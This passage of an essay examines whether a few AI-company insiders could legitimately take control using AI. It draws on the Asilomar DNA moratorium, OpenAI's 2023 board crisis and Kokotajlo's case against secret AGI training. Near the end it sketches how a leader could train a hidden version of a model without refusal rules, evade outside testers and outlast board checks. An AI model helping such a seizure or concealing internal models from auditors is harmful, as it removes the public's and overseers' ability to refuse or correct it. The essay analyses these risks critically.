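How much the five's agreement counts as evidence depends on how they were chosen. If they had been chosen at random, and each had an independent signal that was right 75% of the time, their agreement would turn even odds into 243 to one in favour. But if their leader had approached fifteen people and kept the five who said yes, counting the ten refusals would make the odds 243 to one against. The faction looks the same in both cases, and members who joined late may never have heard about the people who refused.

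Such a faction is easy to assemble in a large company. If 100 people have the necessary access and the plan is worth −1, about 16 of them will mistakenly think it good, which is enough for three unanimous factions of five. Even when all five agree, they are acting unilaterally toward everyone else, because nobody outside the faction has had a say. Their agreement also gives them no right to rule other people, since none of them had that right to begin with.

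The board adds little evidence. If four directors are for the plan, four are against it, and all are equally good judges, their views cancel out, though the objectors' reasons may still matter more than their number. A tied vote also gives the plan no authority, since a motion normally fails on a tie. Even unanimous approval would give the five only limited authority. A board can appoint a chief executive, approve spending or cancel a product, but it can't give the company authority over a country, because it has none itself.

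The government's silence isn't evidence for the plan, since officials can't object to something they haven't heard of. If the five kept quiet because they expected a refusal, that expectation counts against the plan. A government has more authority than a board, because it can permit or forbid things within its territory that a company can't. But one sympathetic official's approval is not a decision made under the country's laws, and no national government can authorise anyone to rule other countries.

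The public probably knows less than the five about technical questions, such as whether the AI would obey them, but it knows more about whether people could live contentedly under their rule. A large group can be reliable even if each member knows only a little. If each person is right 51% of the time and judges independently, a majority of 10,001 people will be right about 98% of the time. Real people's opinions are far from independent, so the five could reasonably give public opinion less weight as evidence than this calculation suggests.

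The public has authority regardless of this calculation, because the five would rule them and they would lose the means to refuse later. That doesn't give everyone a veto over everything that affects them. A company may release a product that most people dislike, and they can then decline to buy it or campaign for a law against it. If the company took control, they could no longer count on being able to do either.

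### Being right and having the right to decide

There are two arguments for consulting people. The epistemic argument is that their views can correct the insider's mistakes. The political argument is that he has no right to decide for them, even if he is correct.

If the insider somehow knew V* exactly, and it was positive, nobody's disagreement could improve his estimate. The epistemic argument would no longer apply, but the political argument would be as strong as before. Similarly, when N = 1, the curse gives a sole leader no reason to doubt himself, but the people he would rule have as much claim to a say as if he had a dozen rivals.

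Lawful bodies may also have the authority to approve a drastic step when their agreement is poor evidence that it would do good, for example if they all relied on the same mistaken briefing. A member of staff who spots the mistake should say so, and perhaps refuse to help. An engineer at a rival company who spots it has no right to veto the step, but people should still take his evidence seriously.

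An insider who expects human extinction has a serious reply to the political argument, because people must be alive to have a say in government. People also accept some emergency action without consent, such as dragging a stranger out of the path of a car. But the stranger would have agreed, there is no time to ask, and the rescuer lets go afterwards. Taking control requires preparation, so there is usually time to ask somebody, and in the insider example the public would object.

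The insider may answer that people would agree if they knew what he knows. He could be right, but he is now relying on his own estimates of the danger and of how people would respond to it, and the epistemic argument applies to both. If a catastrophe were certain and only acting alone could prevent it, many people would think that preventing it mattered more than the right to a say. The political argument would then require much stronger grounds for acting alone, but would not rule it out entirely.

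### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The microbiologists who paused some of their experiments in 1974 faced both arguments. The dispute began three years earlier, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how she mentioned the plan on a summer course and the instructor, Robert Pollack, insisted that she stop. Her supervisor, Paul Berg, saw no real danger at first, but Mertz told him that she wouldn't go ahead. Pollack had no authority over either of them, but they listened because he might be right.

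Berg asked other scientists for their opinions and postponed the experiment that autumn, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). New techniques soon made it much easier to join DNA from different species. In April 1974 Berg and six colleagues met for a day, and in July they published a request that scientists everywhere put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA from other viruses or to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria.

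The group had no power to compel anyone, and any laboratory with the right materials could have gone ahead. Many scientists protested, but everybody observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. A handful of people made the request to the whole world, which one could call unilateral, but they were asking others to wait, and they also called for an international meeting where their colleagues could overrule them.

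That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. About 150 molecular biologists came, about 60 of them from outside the United States. Berg decided the guest list himself. On the last morning they approved a statement that most work should resume under safeguards. Fredrickson reports that only four or five people voted against it. One was James Watson, who had been among the seven at the 1974 meeting. He now wanted the moratorium to end without strict categories like those one working group had proposed. A committee of the National Institutes of Health adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding, which gave it an authority the scientists lacked.

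Most of the voters at Asilomar could both do the experiments and competently judge them. The people living near the laboratories had no vote. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how residents did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for such work. In 1976 the city council imposed its own three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents, including clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor.

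The board allowed research to continue but recommended more safeguards than the national guidelines required, and the city banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment. The board claimed in its report that its broad membership had kept it from worrying about lost grants or departing researchers. If so, widening the vote had epistemic as well as political benefits, because the residents didn't share the scientists' interest in continuing the research.

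In hindsight the caution was probably excessive. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that scientists had by then done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. Watson may have been right about the risk in 1975, but he wasn't entitled to decide for everyone who might have suffered if he was wrong. He also couldn't have proved his case at the time because, as Fredrickson points out, the evidence would have to come from the experiments that people thought might be dangerous.

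The moratorium shows that people can hold back together even when any one of them could go ahead. But they gave up little by waiting, since the pause lasted about seven months and nobody expected it to cause a catastrophe. Fredrickson also observes that researchers usually announce their findings because the credit goes to whoever is first. An insider planning to take control gains nothing by announcing the plan.

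Commercial competition later weakened the scientists' restraint. Yi mentions that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. Berg doubts that a similar conference could settle disputes that involve economic interests or deeply held values. He thinks only politics and majority rule may produce a compromise in those cases. Whether a few people should govern everyone else is a dispute about values, so even the best meeting of AI researchers couldn't settle it for the public.

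### OpenAI's board in 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, said at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had thought about his concerns for about a year before the removal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. RTÉ reports that he spent that year gathering evidence for the directors of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". Another director, Helen Toner, testified that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point but that there was no single cause, according to Newsday.

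Sutskever needed other directors to agree before Altman could be removed, so this was not the unilateralist's curse in the strict sense. The board also wasn't one of several that could each have dismissed Altman, with the harshest deciding for the rest. The directors' agreement may still have been weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they could have inherited any errors in the material Sutskever collected. It is hard to tell how much weaker, since they also had their own dealings with Altman.

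The removal was a lawful check, though a poorly prepared one. A law firm, WilmerHale, later reviewed it. In OpenAI's summary of the findings, the board acted within its "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. The directors had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They also failed to realise that firing him would destabilise the company, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). They had the authority to decide and neglected evidence that they could easily have obtained. (OpenAI published this summary after Altman had returned and Toner had left the board, so it isn't an outsider's verdict.)

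The employees who protested had no formal vote on who ran OpenAI, but the company depended on their work. They may have known things about Altman that the board didn't, but they also had jobs to protect, so their protest doesn't show that the directors had misjudged him.

The case is worrying for anyone relying on a board to restrain a chief executive, because the directors couldn't make the dismissal last. A popular leader who planned to take control might survive in the same way, with the support of staff who knew nothing about the plan. If AI had replaced most of the staff, he might not need their support. The board would then have to be able to cut off his access to the AI systems, because taking away his job title wouldn't be enough.

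### Secrecy

Nobody can give useful advice on a plan they don't know about. According to Fredrickson, Pollack ended his 1971 course by complaining that "no one should be permitted to do the first, most messy experiments in secret". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025).

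He guessed at the time that companies typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after achieving it. He expects the leaders of a project that reaches AGI to wait longer, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and attempts to shut them down. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of those people's warnings to take seriously.

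Kokotajlo expects even leaders who want to seize power to involve the White House. If the president first learned about the project from a whistleblower, he might shut it down. If the leaders had already told him that the technology was dangerous and needed protection from foreign spies, he would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. Telling one powerful official can therefore protect a plan from scrutiny. The five people in the example could truthfully say they had informed the government, even if they had asked no one who was likely to refuse.

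Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify the race, and that the best protection against bad people seizing power was for good people to reach AGI first. He changed his mind partly because he now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that foreign governments will find out through spying, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project even while it was kept secret from Congress. He also now thinks that even good people would be tempted to abuse the power. He says he isn't confident about any of this. If publicity did speed up a reckless rival, an insider would have a real reason for some secrecy.

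His proposals would still keep the model itself away from terrorists. Once a company's AI reached certain benchmark scores, the company would publish the capabilities of its best internal systems. It would let at least ten thousand outside researchers test every model in internal use, under heavy monitoring. It would publish its reasons for thinking it was not endangering anyone, and its employees could criticise those reasons in public without permission.

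Kokotajlo estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, but he concedes that the same tiny group would still make the decisions. The group would have much better evidence. The public would have no more formal authority than before, but it would know enough to demand some.

A plan can be kept from the public and still be subject to outside judgment. Police don't warn suspects about a search, but they usually need a judge's approval first. An insider with a dangerous secret could likewise take it to an independent body that could refuse him. A panel he chose himself, or one that could only advise him, would be a poor substitute.

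### Outside checks on a company leader

A company can let outside evaluators work inside it and examine unreleased models. They might notice a hidden loyalty or an unusual concentration of access, evidence that nobody else could supply. But unless they can stop the work, they depend on the company to act on what they find. A confidentiality agreement might also prevent them from telling anyone else. If they stay for years, they may come to share the staff's assumptions.

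The White House accord with AI companies is voluntary, so it gives outsiders no firm authority over a company leader who decides to break it. It could still help directors and employees object, because they could point to the company's promise. If oversight of the accord depended mainly on the president, Kokotajlo's warning about bringing in one powerful official would apply.

State laws that require audits would give outsiders a firmer position, since a company can't lawfully dismiss an inconvenient audit. How much these laws would restrain a leader depends on who chooses the auditor, whether the audit covers models in internal use, and who sees the results. An independent auditor could check the risk summaries that companies write for California. But a seizure of power might take less time than the interval between audits.

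Developers can also publish rules requiring their AI models to refuse to help anyone, including the developer, seize power illegitimately. If the models obeyed, a leader would need willing human helpers again. The models wouldn't need any political authority to refuse, because refusing to help someone take power is different from taking it. They would still need to judge what was legitimate, and if one copy of a model mistook a lawful emergency order for a coup, thousands of other copies would probably make the same mistake.

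The rules also leave the developer in charge of training. A leader with exclusive access could have a version trained without those rules, and people who tested only the public model would never find it. Evaluators or auditors would have to examine the internal models too, keep checking as they changed, and be free to report their findings to someone who could shut the models down.
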